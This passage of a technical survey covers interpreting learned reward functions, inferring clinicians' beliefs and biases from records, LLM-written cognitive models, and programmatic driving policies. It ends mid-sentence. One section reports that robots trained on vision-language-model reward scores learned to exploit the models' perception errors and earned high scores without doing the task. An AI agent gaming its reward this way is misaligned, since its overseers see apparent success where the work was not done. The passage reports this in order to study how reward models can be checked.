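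Occlusion maps for the Atari game Seaquest showed another unexpected cue, the score display. The displayed score changes at the moment the reward arrives, so the network only had to detect a change in the digits. In Breakout, the display changes one step too late to help, and the network relied on the ball.

### When a changed reward leaves behaviour the same

These cues did less damage than one would expect from the maps. When the researchers put goals in both corners of the grid, the learned reward was about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 otherwise. Those values are wrong, but the reward was still higher for reaching a goal, so agents trained on it did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward.

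Hiding the score in Seaquest made the learned reward much noisier. Agents trained on this noisier reward still scored 540, compared with 712 when the score was visible. Scores for agents trained on the true reward also fell, from 1,746 to 934, so the noisier reward may not account for all of the decline.

The maps correctly indicated that the reward would change, but not whether the change would matter for the agent's behaviour. Michaud and colleagues attribute this to tools that treat all changes in a network's output as equally important. That is more reasonable for a policy than for a reward function, because a policy's output is the agent's behaviour. Multiplying every reward by 100 leaves the best behaviour unchanged, but swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states can change it completely. The researchers conclude that reward functions may need their own methods, and warn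 that maps like these can miss problems and give a false sense of security.

### Simplifying a reward before plotting it

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, built such a method. It searches among rewards that produce the same best behaviour for the simplest one, and plots that instead of the original:

r′ = the reward r̂ with the lowest cost J(r̂), among all r̂ equivalent to r

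They count two rewards as equivalent if potential shaping turns one into the other. The search is then for the function Φ that minimises

J = E[ f( r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) ) ]

where f(x) is either |x| or log(1 + |x|). This cost favours sparse rewards, which are close to zero on most steps. A second cost favours smooth rewards by penalising differences between one step's reward and the next. Φ is a table of numbers in a small world and a neural network in a larger one, and gradient descent adjusts it. The method only needs to evaluate the original reward, so that reward can be any kind of network.

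In one test, Jenner and Gleave took a 10 by 10 grid with a reward of 1 on a goal square and 0 elsewhere, and disguised the reward by shaping it with the distance to the goal. If, for example, Φ is minus the distance and γ is 0.9, an agent five squares from the goal gets 1.4 for a step closer, 0.5 for staying still and −0.4 for a step away. Similar numbers fill the whole grid, so the goal is hard to pick out. After preprocessing, the plot again showed something close to a single rewarded square. The method also worked with random shaping, and on a second grid that rewarded a diagonal path to the goal.

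The method worked less well on rewards learned from demonstrations or comparisons, which remained hard to read on the grids. In mountain car, a standard task in which a weak car has to climb a hill, the curves of reward over time became clearer but stayed noisy. Because the method had already recovered a clean curve from a shaped version of the true reward, Jenner and Gleave think the remaining noise reflects real errors in the learned reward. Finding such errors is useful, but an engineer still can't tell from them how an agent trained on the reward would behave.

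### Is the simplest reward the true one?

The two-state agent from earlier, which can stay where it is or move between A and B, shows that it need not be. Suppose an engineer writes the presence reward, which gives 1 for every step that ends in B, and applies the sparsity cost with f(x) = |x|, weighting all four steps equally. The cost is lowest when Φ(A) = 5.26 and Φ(B) = 4.74.

| Reward | A → A | A → B | B → B | B → A | Total size |
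|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Arrival | 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 | 20 |
| Simplest equivalent | −0.53 | 0 | 0.53 | 0 | 1.05 |

The method replaces the engineer's reward with one that appears to penalize staying in A and give no reward or penalty for moving. An economist would get the same reward by fixing the value of "move" at zero. Choosing the simplest reward is one more way to pick a member of the family, and its simplicity is not evidence of what anyone intended. On the goal grid, the simplest reward matched the true one because the true one was already sparse.

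Jenner and Gleave say that no single cost function captures readability, and suggest showing people the simplest reward under each of several cost functions. A reader who compares plots of these equivalent rewards can also tell which features come from the choice of cost function.

They also point out that shaping can make a task easier or harder to learn, so an agent trained on the original reward may behave differently from one trained on the simplified version. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still presents their method as a way to evaluate a reward, and gives watching the resulting policy as the alternative.

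### Comparing two stretches of behaviour

In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) explain a reward function by showing a short stretch of behaviour beside an altered one that starts in the same state, with the average reward of each. If a car gets an average reward of 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving, a reader might guess that the reward function penalises swerving, or getting close to the other lane.

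Some pairs are more helpful than others, so the method scores each pair by a weighted sum of six criteria.

| Criterion | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Validity | A large difference between the two rewards |
| Proximity | Stretches with similar positions and actions |
| Diversity | Pairs unlike those already shown |
| State importance | Starting points where the policy strongly prefers some actions |
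| Realisticness | Altered stretches that earn a high reward, as a trained agent's would |
| Sparsity | Short stretches |

Wehner and colleagues generate pairs in two ways. The simpler method makes the agent deviate from its original path three times and then lets its policy take over. The second method builds the altered stretch one action at a time, by trying random continuations, scoring the resulting pairs and keeping the most promising action. Both methods try every starting point in a recorded trajectory and return the pair with the highest score. The second method's pairs scored 1.44 on average, against 1.32 for the simpler method and 1.10 for random pairs, but each pair took 15 seconds to generate instead of 5.

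Wehner and colleagues tested the explanations on a grid world where an agent rescues seven people from a burning building. The reward was a network fitted to 1,000 expert demonstrations. A second neural network stood in for the human reader. It was trained on 800 pairs, described by 46 features such as the number of people saved, and then predicted the average reward of unseen stretches. It did best when trained on pairs from the search, and much worse when trained on random ones. But the best correlation between predicted and actual rewards was at most 0.60, so the predictions accounted for at most 36% of the variation. Wehner and colleagues suggest that the features lost some detail, and note that the learned reward often gave different values to apparently similar situations.

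So the pairs contain information about the reward, but nobody has shown that people can extract it. A person would not study 800 pairs, and may need different pairs from the ones that suit the network. For instance, keeping the stretches short made little difference to the network, but it may matter more to people, who can compare only a few things at once. The experiment also didn't test whether pairs work better than the same number of single stretches.

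Potential shaping can mislead readers here too. If a pair contrasts moving from A to B with staying in A, the two options would differ by 1 under the presence reward and by 10 under the equivalent arrival reward. Simplifying the reward first would remove this discrepancy.

### Contrasts for robot rewards

By 2026, many robot reward functions were vision-language models, which take a video and an instruction such as "pull the drawer out" and return a score. In examples from *RoboReward* (2026), one of these models, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, gave five out of five to a robot that left the drawer closed and two out of five to one that opened it.

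Such errors matter more once an agent trains on the scores. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) found that robots trained on scores from models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro quickly learned to exploit the models' mistakes in perception, earning high scores without doing the task.

Developers often check these rewards by confirming that the score rises during successful demonstrations, but a score that only tracked elapsed time would also pass this test. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead compares cases that such a score, or one that only detects movement, would get wrong. Its 1,117 videos of real robots include movements that had no effect, objects put in the wrong place, successes that the robot later undid, and attempts filmed from angles that hid the outcome.

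Across 27 reward models and other evaluators, the best final scores were accurate enough to identify successful attempts. But the moment-by-moment scores followed how far an attempt had progressed more closely than the actual state of the task, and no model's output indicated that the decisive view was missing. These video contrasts serve the same purpose as the handmade grids of Michaud and colleagues, with the advantage that they show real robot behavior.

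Schroeder and colleagues built a reward model that writes a short explanation of what has changed and what remains to be done before it gives each score. Robots trained only on its scores learned 24 of 40 new tasks, compared with fewer than 10 for each of the other reward models. An engineer can read the explanations to look for errors in perception. However, training a model to write an explanation and a score together doesn't guarantee that the score depends on the explanation. An engineer could test this by editing the explanation and seeing whether the score changes.

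### Correcting a reward through its explanations

An explanation can also help fix the reward. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car whose training data show drivers stopping for people with dogs but include no dogs on their own. Several rewards fit these data, including one for stopping for people with dogs, one for stopping for people or dogs, and one for stopping for any object, even leaves. The method has four steps.

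1. Compute a probability distribution over rewards from ranked trajectories, and take the most probable one.
2. Have a tester choose a recorded situation. The system reports its reward there and how much each feature contributed.
3. Ask the tester to accept or reject this explanation. After a rejection, the tester can supply the right one, or the system shows an explanation from another plausible reward and the tester picks the better of the two.
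4. Rule out rewards that conflict with the tester's answers, and repeat until the most probable reward passes every test.

If the reward gives a dog almost no weight when a person is walking it, the tester can reject the reward without seeing a dog alone. When the reward is a neural network, the fourth step instead retrains it, penalizing explanations that differ from the ones the tester preferred.

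Mahmud and colleagues tested this in five small domains, each with a misleading gap or coincidence in its training data. The table shows the average true reward that agents earned in new situations. The two middle columns differ only in the kind of explanation the tester compared.

| Domain | Problem in the training data | Trajectories only | With gradients | With saliency maps | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
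| Water World | Water always in the same places | −6.33 | −2.00 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Dog Walk | No dogs without people | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| Lava Land | No lava | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| Route planning | Good phone signal on accident-prone roads | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| Coin Rush | Coins and enemies always the same colours | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

Gradient explanations brought agents close to the best possible reward in four domains and part of the way there in route planning. More trajectories would not have done the same, because the additional ones had the same gaps as the earlier ones. Accuracy therefore stopped improving after 128 trajectories for the simpler rewards and 1,024 for the neural networks.

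In Dog Walk, agents ended up much worse off with saliency maps than with no explanations. These maps show the size of each gradient without its sign, so the tester could see that dogs mattered but not whether the reward was for stopping or for driving on. The gradient maps of Michaud and colleagues also leave out the sign.

The method's theory assumes that the tester always ranks explanations correctly, and Mahmud and colleagues report no trial with human testers. In the domains with simpler rewards, the tester had to compare 64 pairs of explanations. The explanations also need features that a person recognises, such as "dog", and a reward that works from raw images doesn't provide them.

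In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for such features by asking for reasons in ordinary language during training. In their simulated tasks, a robot arm should handle the larger of two cubes, but in each task's training data the larger cube is always the same colour. A standard reward trained on images for the picking task ranked 83% of comparisons correctly. When the researchers swapped the colours, its accuracy fell to 17%, well below chance, which shows that the reward had learned to score one colour higher.

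The method turns the reason "the cube is larger" into a direction in the network's internal representation, and trains the reward so that differences along that direction explain the preference. Accuracy after the swap rose to 71% when the network trained on two tasks and 96% when it trained on four. A program supplied the reasons, and people may give vaguer or less reliable ones.

People can also correct a robot by rearranging the scene, as Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) propose in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*. If someone pushes a robot arm away from a laptop with a cup beside it, the robot can't tell which object to avoid. When the researchers plotted the cost learned from such pushes across the arm's reach, it was high around the original positions of both objects. When they instead moved the laptop and left the arm's path unchanged, one of the models learned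 a cost close to the true one. The researchers made all the corrections themselves and plan to study whether people naturally choose to move the robot or the object.

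## What can recorded decisions reveal besides a reward?

Suppose two doctors diagnose a disease after two positive tests, when a careful colleague would wait for a third. The first doctor overestimates the test's accuracy, while the second knows its accuracy but accepts less certainty. Teaching them how accurate the test is would help only the first. Yet IRL would infer much the same reward for both, with too small a penalty for wrong diagnoses.

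To tell these doctors apart, an analyst has to model their beliefs and the limits on their effort as well as their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't determine all of these at once, so every method has to make assumptions about some of them to learn the rest.

### How economists separate preferences from beliefs

Economists' dynamic discrete choice models contain a reward, a discount factor and beliefs about where each action leads. Rawat and Rust show why choices alone can't identify these by counting the unknowns. For the agent that can stay or move between states A and B, we can estimate two numbers from recorded behaviour, the probability of moving from each state. The model has seven unknowns: a discount factor, four beliefs about how likely each action is to lead to B, and the two rewards that remain after the analyst sets the reward for one action in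 each state to zero.

Economists usually separate beliefs from preferences by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The analyst estimates those probabilities from the records, fixes the discount factor, and attributes the remaining pattern in the choices to preferences. This assumption rules out a doctor who overestimates a test, so the analyst has to attribute the early diagnosis to the doctor's preferences. Rawat and Rust point out that IRL methods that learn directly from recorded transitions rely on the same assumption implicitly.

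When the reward is obvious, researchers can assume it and use recorded decisions to infer the agent's beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. They could then treat the direction of each serve as evidence of how the server thinks direction affects the chance of winning. They concluded that the players served suboptimally because their beliefs were distorted. Assuming the reward is more convincing for tennis than it would be for medicine, where people disagree about the goal. Even in tennis, a player who was saving energy for the next game would appear to have mistaken beliefs.

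Limited attention is another possible cause of poor choices. Hoiles and colleagues, also covered in the review, modelled YouTube commenters as needing effort to learn about their situation, and inferred both the amount of effort and the reward from their choices. Rawat and Rust say relatively little work has so far examined whether suboptimal behaviour comes from an inability to optimise or from irrational beliefs.

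### Beliefs about a hidden illness

A doctor usually can't observe an illness directly and has to judge it from test results. *Explaining by Imitating* (Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues, 2021) introduced INTERPOLE, a method that describes how a doctor's beliefs change with each result and which beliefs lead to which actions, without inferring a reward.

A belief b gives a probability to each possible condition, such as healthy or sick. After the doctor takes action a and sees result z, the belief in each condition s′ becomes proportional to

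O(z | a, s′) × Σₛ b(s) T(s′ | s, a)

T describes how the doctor thinks the illness develops, and O describes how likely the doctor thinks each result is for a patient in each condition. Neither has to match reality. The doctor then chooses an action with probability

P(a | b) ∝ exp(−η ‖b − μₐ‖²)

Each action has its own point μₐ in the space of beliefs, and the doctor tends to take the action whose point is nearest to the current belief. The boundary between two actions is the set of beliefs equally near to both their points, and η sets how sharply the doctor's choices change across it.

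Suppose a doctor initially thinks a patient has a 50% chance of being healthy. A test comes back negative for 70% of healthy patients and 30% of sick ones, but the doctor thinks the figure for sick patients is only 20%.

| Negative results so far | Doctor's belief that the patient is healthy | Belief based on the true error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 78% | 70% |
| 2 | 92% | 84% |

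Suppose the point for "test again" is at 70% healthy and the point for "declare healthy" is at 100%, so that the boundary is at 85%. With η = 30, the doctor orders another test 93% of the time after one negative result and declares the patient healthy 94% of the time after two. An analyst who assumed that the doctor knew the true error rate would think the doctor had declared the patient healthy at 84%. The analyst would therefore place the boundary between 70% and 84%, which would make the doctor seem less demanding than they are.

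INTERPOLE learns T, O, the starting belief, η and all the points together. It alternates between estimating each patient's hidden condition and adjusting the parameters to make the recorded results and actions more probable. If it learned a reward instead of the points, every adjustment would require working out the doctor's best policy again, a calculation that Hüyük and colleagues show is intractable.

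One experiment with INTERPOLE used a simulated doctor who, like the one above, underestimated how often the test misses the disease. This doctor declared patients healthy at about 90% confidence. INTERPOLE recovered a threshold of about 90%, while a method that first estimated the test's true accuracy recovered about 70%. Both methods reproduced the doctor's habit of stopping after two negative results.

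In a simulation with an unbiased doctor, INTERPOLE and an IRL method predicted the time of diagnosis about equally well, with errors of 5.38 and 5.42. But the IRL method's error in reconstructing the doctor's beliefs was more than 40 times as large as INTERPOLE's. A method can therefore predict behaviour well and still get the beliefs wrong. The simulated doctors updated their beliefs by the formula that INTERPOLE assumes, which gave it an advantage it may not have with real doctors.

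The real data came from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, which followed 1,737 patients with visits every six months. INTERPOLE modelled doctors as holding beliefs about which of three conditions a patient was in (normal functioning, mild cognitive impairment or dementia) and deciding at each visit whether to order an MRI scan. One patient got no scan at the first two visits, although the typical policy strongly favoured one. A scan at the third visit made the doctor nearly certain of impairment, 12 months later than necessary. Hüyük and colleagues found this pattern in 6.5% of patients. They also estimated that 19% of scans may have been unnecessary, because no possible result would have changed the doctor's beliefs much.

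These percentages depend on a model that predicts the scans poorly. Given one visit with a scan and one without, INTERPOLE ranked them correctly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network reached only 61%, so the limitation may be in the records rather than in INTERPOLE. An analyst needs to know when a scan was due to call it late, and a model this weak gives only a rough idea. The percentages are therefore better suited to choosing which cases to review than to judging the doctors. All nine clinicians surveyed preferred INTERPOLE's record of changing beliefs to the raw history, and seven preferred its boundaries to a reward function.

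### Fixing the goal and learning the bias

INTERPOLE can show that a doctor's beliefs are unusual, but it has no parameter for, say, optimism that an auditor could compare between doctors. Jarrett and colleagues provide a general way to build such parameters, which they call inverse decision modelling. It has three parts:

- A *planner* takes a decision problem and a set of parameters, and returns behaviour.
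- An *inverse planner* works from behaviour back to parameters. The analyst fixes some of them by assumption, and the inverse planner finds the values of the others that best reproduce the behaviour.
- A *projection* runs the planner on the recovered parameters. This gives the model's closest imitation of the recorded behaviour.

If a doctor orders more scans on Mondays and no parameter can represent this, the projection leaves it out. In ordinary IRL, the analyst fixes the agent's beliefs and degree of rationality and learns only the reward. In their main example, Jarrett and colleagues instead fix the reward and learn three parameters that describe departures from perfect rationality. They justify fixing the reward by arguing that an investigator can often state roughly how heavily to penalize tests and wrong diagnoses.

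*Flexibility* (1/α) is how readily the agent abandons its default choices for better ones:

P(a | b) ∝ default(a) × exp(Q(b, a) / α)

If the default is to choose every action equally often, this has the same form as the Boltzmann formula, with 1/α in place of β.

*Optimism* (1/β) is how far the agent favours versions of the world in which its action would pay off:

weight on version m ∝ prior(m) × exp(K(b, a, m) / β)

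K is the value of the action if version m is true. Suppose the evidence makes it equally likely that a test is 60% or 80% accurate. Ordering the test is worth 3 in the first case and 5 in the second. With β = 1.25, the agent puts 83% of the weight on the 80% version. With β = 1,000, the weights stay almost equal. A negative β would make the agent pessimistic.

*Adaptivity* (1/η) is how well the agent tolerates surprising changes in its beliefs. (This η is unrelated to the one in INTERPOLE.) An agent with low adaptivity has difficulty absorbing new evidence, so it makes a diagnosis based on less evidence.

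Jarrett and colleagues then simulated the two doctors from the start of this section. The reward was −1 for each test, 10 for a correct diagnosis and −36 for a wrong one. The optimistic doctor overrated the evidence, while the doctor with low adaptivity judged it correctly but stopped early. Both diagnosed after two positive results, where a rational doctor would have waited for three. Their method recovered the difference between the doctors from 1,000 simulated patients, but Bayesian IRL could not. It estimated the ratio of the penalty for a wrong diagnosis to the reward for a correct one as 2.7 for the optimistic doctor and 2.6 for the other, although the true ratio was 3.6 for both.

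They also applied the method to the Alzheimer's records. β was 3.86 for all patients together, 602 for carriers of a gene that raises the risk of the disease, 921 for women and 2,265 for patients over 75. They concluded that clinicians were less optimistic about these three groups, in line with medical knowledge about who is at risk. But the order of the three groups means very little, because optimism is 1/β, so clinicians were practically neutral about all of them. If one version of the world makes an action worth 1 more than another does, that version gets about 30% more weight at β = 3.86 but only 0.2% more at β = 602.

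The contrast with patients as a whole is much larger, but it depends on the fixed reward, which subtracted 1 for a scan and added 2.5 for reaching 90% certainty about the patient's condition. If clinicians value certainty more for patients at high risk, the model can't represent this as a preference and may represent it as a difference in optimism. Jarrett and colleagues say that the parameters give an "as-if" interpretation of behaviour and don't describe what happens in a clinician's brain.

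### Decision trees that remember the patient

Pace, Chan and van der Schaar (2022), in *POETREE*, leave out beliefs and describe directly how observations lead to actions. They chose decision trees because many clinical guidelines already take that form. At each branching point, the probability of going right is

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + c)))

where x contains the latest observations and a summary of the patient's history, and w and c are learned numbers. Each leaf holds a probability for every action, a new summary to use at the next visit, and a forecast of the next observations. Training starts with one branching point and tries to split each leaf in turn. It keeps a split only if predictions improve on data set aside for checking, and it finally removes branches that few patients reach.

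To make the tree readable, the researchers keep only the largest weight at each branching point, so that each point compares one variable with a threshold. A reader therefore sees a simplified version of the trained tree. The summary of the patient's history is also a list of numbers with no medical names, so a reader can see its effect only in how the tree changes from one visit to the next.

In a simulation, the doctor treated anyone who had tested positive at any of the last three visits. POETREE ranked 99% of pairs of treated and untreated visits correctly, against 84% for INTERPOLE. For 1,625 of the Alzheimer's patients, POETREE learned to order another scan when the hippocampus (a brain region involved in memory) was small but the dementia rating wasn't yet severe, and to stop once it was. Published guidelines likewise recommend investigation only until the diagnosis is confirmed.

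| Model | Scans for Alzheimer's patients | Antibiotics in intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| POETREE | 62% | 68% |
| Neural network with memory | 59% | 67% |
| INTERPOLE | 44% | 65% |
| Ordinary decision tree without history | 53% | 50% |

The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model ranked correctly. INTERPOLE's 44% on the scans is worse than guessing, and far below the 60% that its developers reported on nearly the same patients. Results on this dataset evidently depend heavily on how researchers prepare the data and fit the model, so POETREE's small lead over the neural network is weak evidence that it is the better model. The best three models were also close on the antibiotics data, which covered 4,222 patients.

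Pace and colleagues used the tree to look for anomalies. At 8.4% of visits, it predicted a scan with 90% certainty but the doctor didn't order one, and 6.7% of patients seemed to get such a scan late. If the 90% is accurate, though, one in ten predictions made with that certainty should fail, so many of the anomalies could be ordinary variation. INTERPOLE gave a similar figure for late scans, 6.5%, but two weak models of the same records can easily agree without either being right about which patients needed a scan.

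### Cognitive models as Python functions

In many psychology experiments, the researchers know the reward because they pay it out themselves. They want to find out how people or animals learn from it. For example, a participant might choose repeatedly between two options that pay out at unknown rates. A simple model of the participant keeps a value for each option and updates it after every choice:

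new value = old value + rate × (payout − old value)

With a learning rate of 0.3, a payout of 1 raises an option's value from 0.5 to 0.65. The model then favours the option with the higher value. An extra line of code could represent habit by adding a bonus for repeating the last choice. Researchers fit the rate and the bonus to each participant's choices, and compare versions of the model by how well they predict choices.

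Scientists normally write such models by hand. In *Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models*, Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write them. Their system, GeCCo, gives the language model the task instructions, some participants' data and a template function, and prompts it to write candidate models in Python. GeCCo then fits each candidate to data, tells the language model how well the candidate predicted, and prompts it for better ones. The researchers tested GeCCo with open-weight language models of about 70 billion parameters on tasks in decision-making, learning, planning and working memory, and found that the generated models matched or beat the best ones in the literature.

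In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (2025), Castro, Tomasev and colleagues searched for programs that predict the choices of three species on a reward-learning task for which scientists had already built many models. They used FunSearch, an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites the more successful programs. The search scored each program after fitting its parameters to the training data. The best programs predicted choices more accurately than the leading handwritten model for each species. According to *Can LLMs be used to discover interpretable models* (2025), a thread about the project, these programs also matched a neural network that the researchers trained as a rough upper limit on accuracy.

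Equalling the network is impressive because it suggests that the programs missed little of the predictable structure in the choices. But according to the thread, repeated searches produced quite different programs with similar accuracy, so a scientist who ran the search once could mistake its program for the only good explanation.

A generated program's score can also be inflated by a mistake in its own code, because GeCCo lets each program calculate how probable it made the participant's choices. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026), which later compared GeCCo with a system called DisCo, therefore included a check that each program's reported score agreed with its predictions. Each system ran five times per task and generated 200 candidates per run, and the score comparison excluded any run whose final model failed the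 checks.

### Programs for wrong answers

In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) looked for a separate program behind each wrong answer to puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

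The method starts from a program for the correct rule. It gives a language model the puzzle, the program and someone's wrong answer, and the model proposes changes to at most two, four or eight lines. The system runs each changed program and keeps it only if it reproduces the wrong answer, allowing up to two mismatched squares on larger grids. It makes 15 attempts per answer. In one puzzle, the solver should colour every shape blue except the odd one out, which should be red. The most common wrong answer is reproduced by a program that makes the rightmost shape red, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third.

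The researchers removed likely slips, such as answers with one or two wrong squares, and applied the method to 7,402 wrong attempts by people. It found a program for 49% of them. For the half of the puzzles that had handwritten solutions, it explained 52.5% of the wrong attempts, while an exhaustive search of more than 16 million single-line changes explained 26%.

The programs were 19% shorter than the correct ones on those puzzles. Part of this difference comes from the method, which can replace or delete lines but never add them. When the researchers gave the method correct answers instead, the programs were still 5% shorter. The remaining difference suggests that people often use simpler rules than the puzzle requires. But people who used overly complicated rules are probably among the half the method couldn't explain, so the tendency may be weaker among wrong answers in general.

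About 21% of the explained attempts had programs that fitted only some of the examples. On the puzzles with handwritten solutions, 41% of these programs fitted the first example or examples on the screen, and 17% fitted the last. LeGris and colleagues suggest that people stop checking once a rule seems good enough, but they note that puzzle designers may put simpler examples first, which would produce the same pattern. In another 1.7% of attempts, the program fitted every example, so the person's rule was arguably as valid as the official one.

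They repeated the analysis on two language models, one of them at three levels of reasoning effort. The last column shows how much shorter the programs for wrong answers were than the control programs.

| Model | Puzzles solved | Extra shortening |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 12% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51% | 23% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25% | 29% |

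The three rows for GPT-OSS-120B are good evidence that limited effort leads to simpler rules, because only the effort changed. We can't conclude that people simplify for the same reason. People solved about 60% of the puzzles at the first attempt, and a puzzle's difficulty for people was only weakly related to its difficulty for the models. When they made errors, the models also more often added arithmetic, such as doubling a number, while people more often skipped a drawing or colouring step.

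### Does a good fit show how someone decided?

Rawat and Rust give an extreme example of a reward that fits the decisions perfectly but explains nothing, because it only restates the policy. They set the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the agent takes it. If a doctor orders a scan at 80% of visits, the reward is log 0.8 = −0.22 for ordering one and log 0.2 = −1.61 for not ordering one. The noisy choice formula turns these numbers back into exactly 80% and 20%. This works for any policy that gives every action some chance, because these rewards make the soft value of every state zero, so the future has no effect on the choice.

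Testing a model on new data guards against merely memorising the old data, but it can't distinguish between two models that always predict the same choices. Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an automated science of the mind*, regard this as a central problem for automated searches and propose using brain recordings to help solve it. The learning model above calculates the gap between each payout and the current value. If a rival model predicts the same choices without calculating that gap, a brain signal that tracks the gap would be evidence for the learning model.

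The puzzle study shows how common such rivals are. LeGris and colleagues created 148 wrong answers by making known changes to correct programs, then ran their method on the answers. With enough changes allowed, it reproduced all but one of the answers, but it found the program that had generated the answer in only about two thirds of cases. In one puzzle, the solver has to expand single squares into three-by-three blocks of a new colour. A wrong answer in which the centre keeps its old colour could come from recolouring only the background squares, or from drawing the outline and forgetting to fill it in. LeGris and colleagues suggest recording response times and eye movements, or asking people to think aloud, to learn how they reached their rules.

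A change in the situation can also separate explanations that fit the old records equally well. Rawat and Rust cite field experiments in which researchers fitted an economic model to a control group and accurately predicted how a treatment group would respond to the change. If the two doctors who diagnose too early were shown the test's true error rate, the one who had overestimated the test's accuracy should start waiting for a third result, and the one who settles for less certainty should carry on as before.

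## How can an agent's policy be written as a program?

A programmatic policy is an agent's policy written as a program. A program that describes a trained controller can replace that controller, whereas researchers can only compare a program that describes a person with what that person did. If a few lines of code drive a car well enough, engineers can install the code, and anyone who reads it can work out how the car will respond to any sensor reading.

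In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) developed a way to learn policies written as programs and tested it mainly on a simulated racing car. Their framework, PIRL, has a small programming language for policies and lets engineers limit which programs are allowed. It then searches for a good program within those limits.

### A small language and a sketch

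A PIRL program takes the history of sensor readings and returns an action. The language contains numbers, variables, basic operations such as addition and comparison, and two functions for handling history. *Peek* returns a single reading, such as the latest one. *Fold* combines a series of readings, for example by adding them up.

Even this small language allows an enormous number of programs, and very few of them can drive. The engineer therefore writes a *sketch*, a grammar that permits only programs of a certain shape. The sketch for the racing car permits PID controllers and if-then-else conditions that switch between them. A PID controller is a standard engineering device that holds a measurement near a target:

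output = c₁ × (target − latest reading) + c₂ × (sum of recent gaps) + c₃ × (previous reading − latest reading)

The first term responds to the current gap between the reading and the target, the second responds to a gap that persists, and the third responds to rapid change. The engineer chooses this structure for the driver in advance, and the search then finds which sensors to use, when to switch and what the numbers should be.

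### A search guided by a neural network

Verma and colleagues train a neural network by ordinary reinforcement learning, then search for a program that imitates it. They call this neurally directed program search. Trying many programs and keeping those that earn the most reward works badly, because a small change to a racing program, for example, can turn a good lap into a crash.

1. Train the network and record its sensor readings and actions over one lap.
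2. Generate a pool of programs that roughly reproduce those actions. Test each of them on the track and start from the one that earns the most reward.
3. Let the current program drive a lap. Record the situations it gets into, ask the network what it would do in each, and add the answers to the data.
4. Create variants of the program by removing parts of it and regrowing them under the sketch's rules, trying shorter variants first. Tune the numbers in each variant, and keep the variant whose actions are closest to the network's across all the data.
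5. Return to step 3, and stop when the reward no longer improves.

Step 3 deals with the weakness of behavioural cloning. A half-finished program may, for example, steer towards a wall. The network never does, so recordings of its driving don't show how to recover.

### Reading the driver

The network receives readings from 29 sensors. The acceleration program that the search found on the Aalborg track uses two of them: TrackPos, the car's distance from the middle of the track, and RPM, the engine speed on a scale from 0 to 1. In simplified notation, the program is:

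target = 0.44 if TrackPos is between −0.001 and 0.001, and 0.40 otherwise

acceleration = 3.97 × (target − RPM) + 0.01 × (sum of the last five gaps) + 48.79 × (previous RPM − RPM)

If RPM has been steady at 0.42, the output in the middle of the track is 3.97 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.08, so the car accelerates gently. Anywhere else the output is −0.08, and the car doesn't accelerate. If RPM has just risen from 0.41 to 0.42, the last term contributes −0.49, about six times the size of the first, so the program mostly resists changes in engine speed.

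The steering program is even simpler. It is a single PID controller that uses only TrackPos and has a target of 0, the middle of the track.

Neither program uses information about the road ahead. The car steers towards the middle and keeps roughly the same engine speed on straights and bends. This suggests it will be slow, because a speed that is safe on the bends is lower than necessary on the straights.

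The condition in the acceleration program matters less than it looks. TrackPos normally runs from −1 to 1, so the higher target applies in only a thousandth of that range. When the researchers ran the search without allowing conditions, the program it found was six seconds slower on Aalborg and only 0.04 seconds slower on the other track.

| Driver | Lap on CG-Speedway-1 | Lap on Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
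| Neural network | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| Program from the full search | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| Program without conditions | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Search without the network | 2:07.09 | None found |
| Search without the sketch | None found | None found |
| Search without the added situations | None found | None found |

"None found" means that 12 hours of searching produced no program that could finish the race. The search therefore needed both the sketch and the added situations on both tracks. The full search produced programs that were 13% slower than the network on the easier track and 45% slower on Aalborg.

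The programs also steered more smoothly than the networks and coped better with faulty sensors. When the two sensors that the programs use failed half the time, the program for Aalborg drove 1,477 metres before crashing, while the network drove 71.

### Do programs transfer better than networks?

Verma and colleagues then tried the drivers on new tracks. The programs completed all four, while the networks crashed on every one.

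Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs succeeded because they drove slowly. To test this, they changed the networks' reward, which has the form

reward = β × (speed along the track) − (speed across the track) − speed × (distance from the middle)

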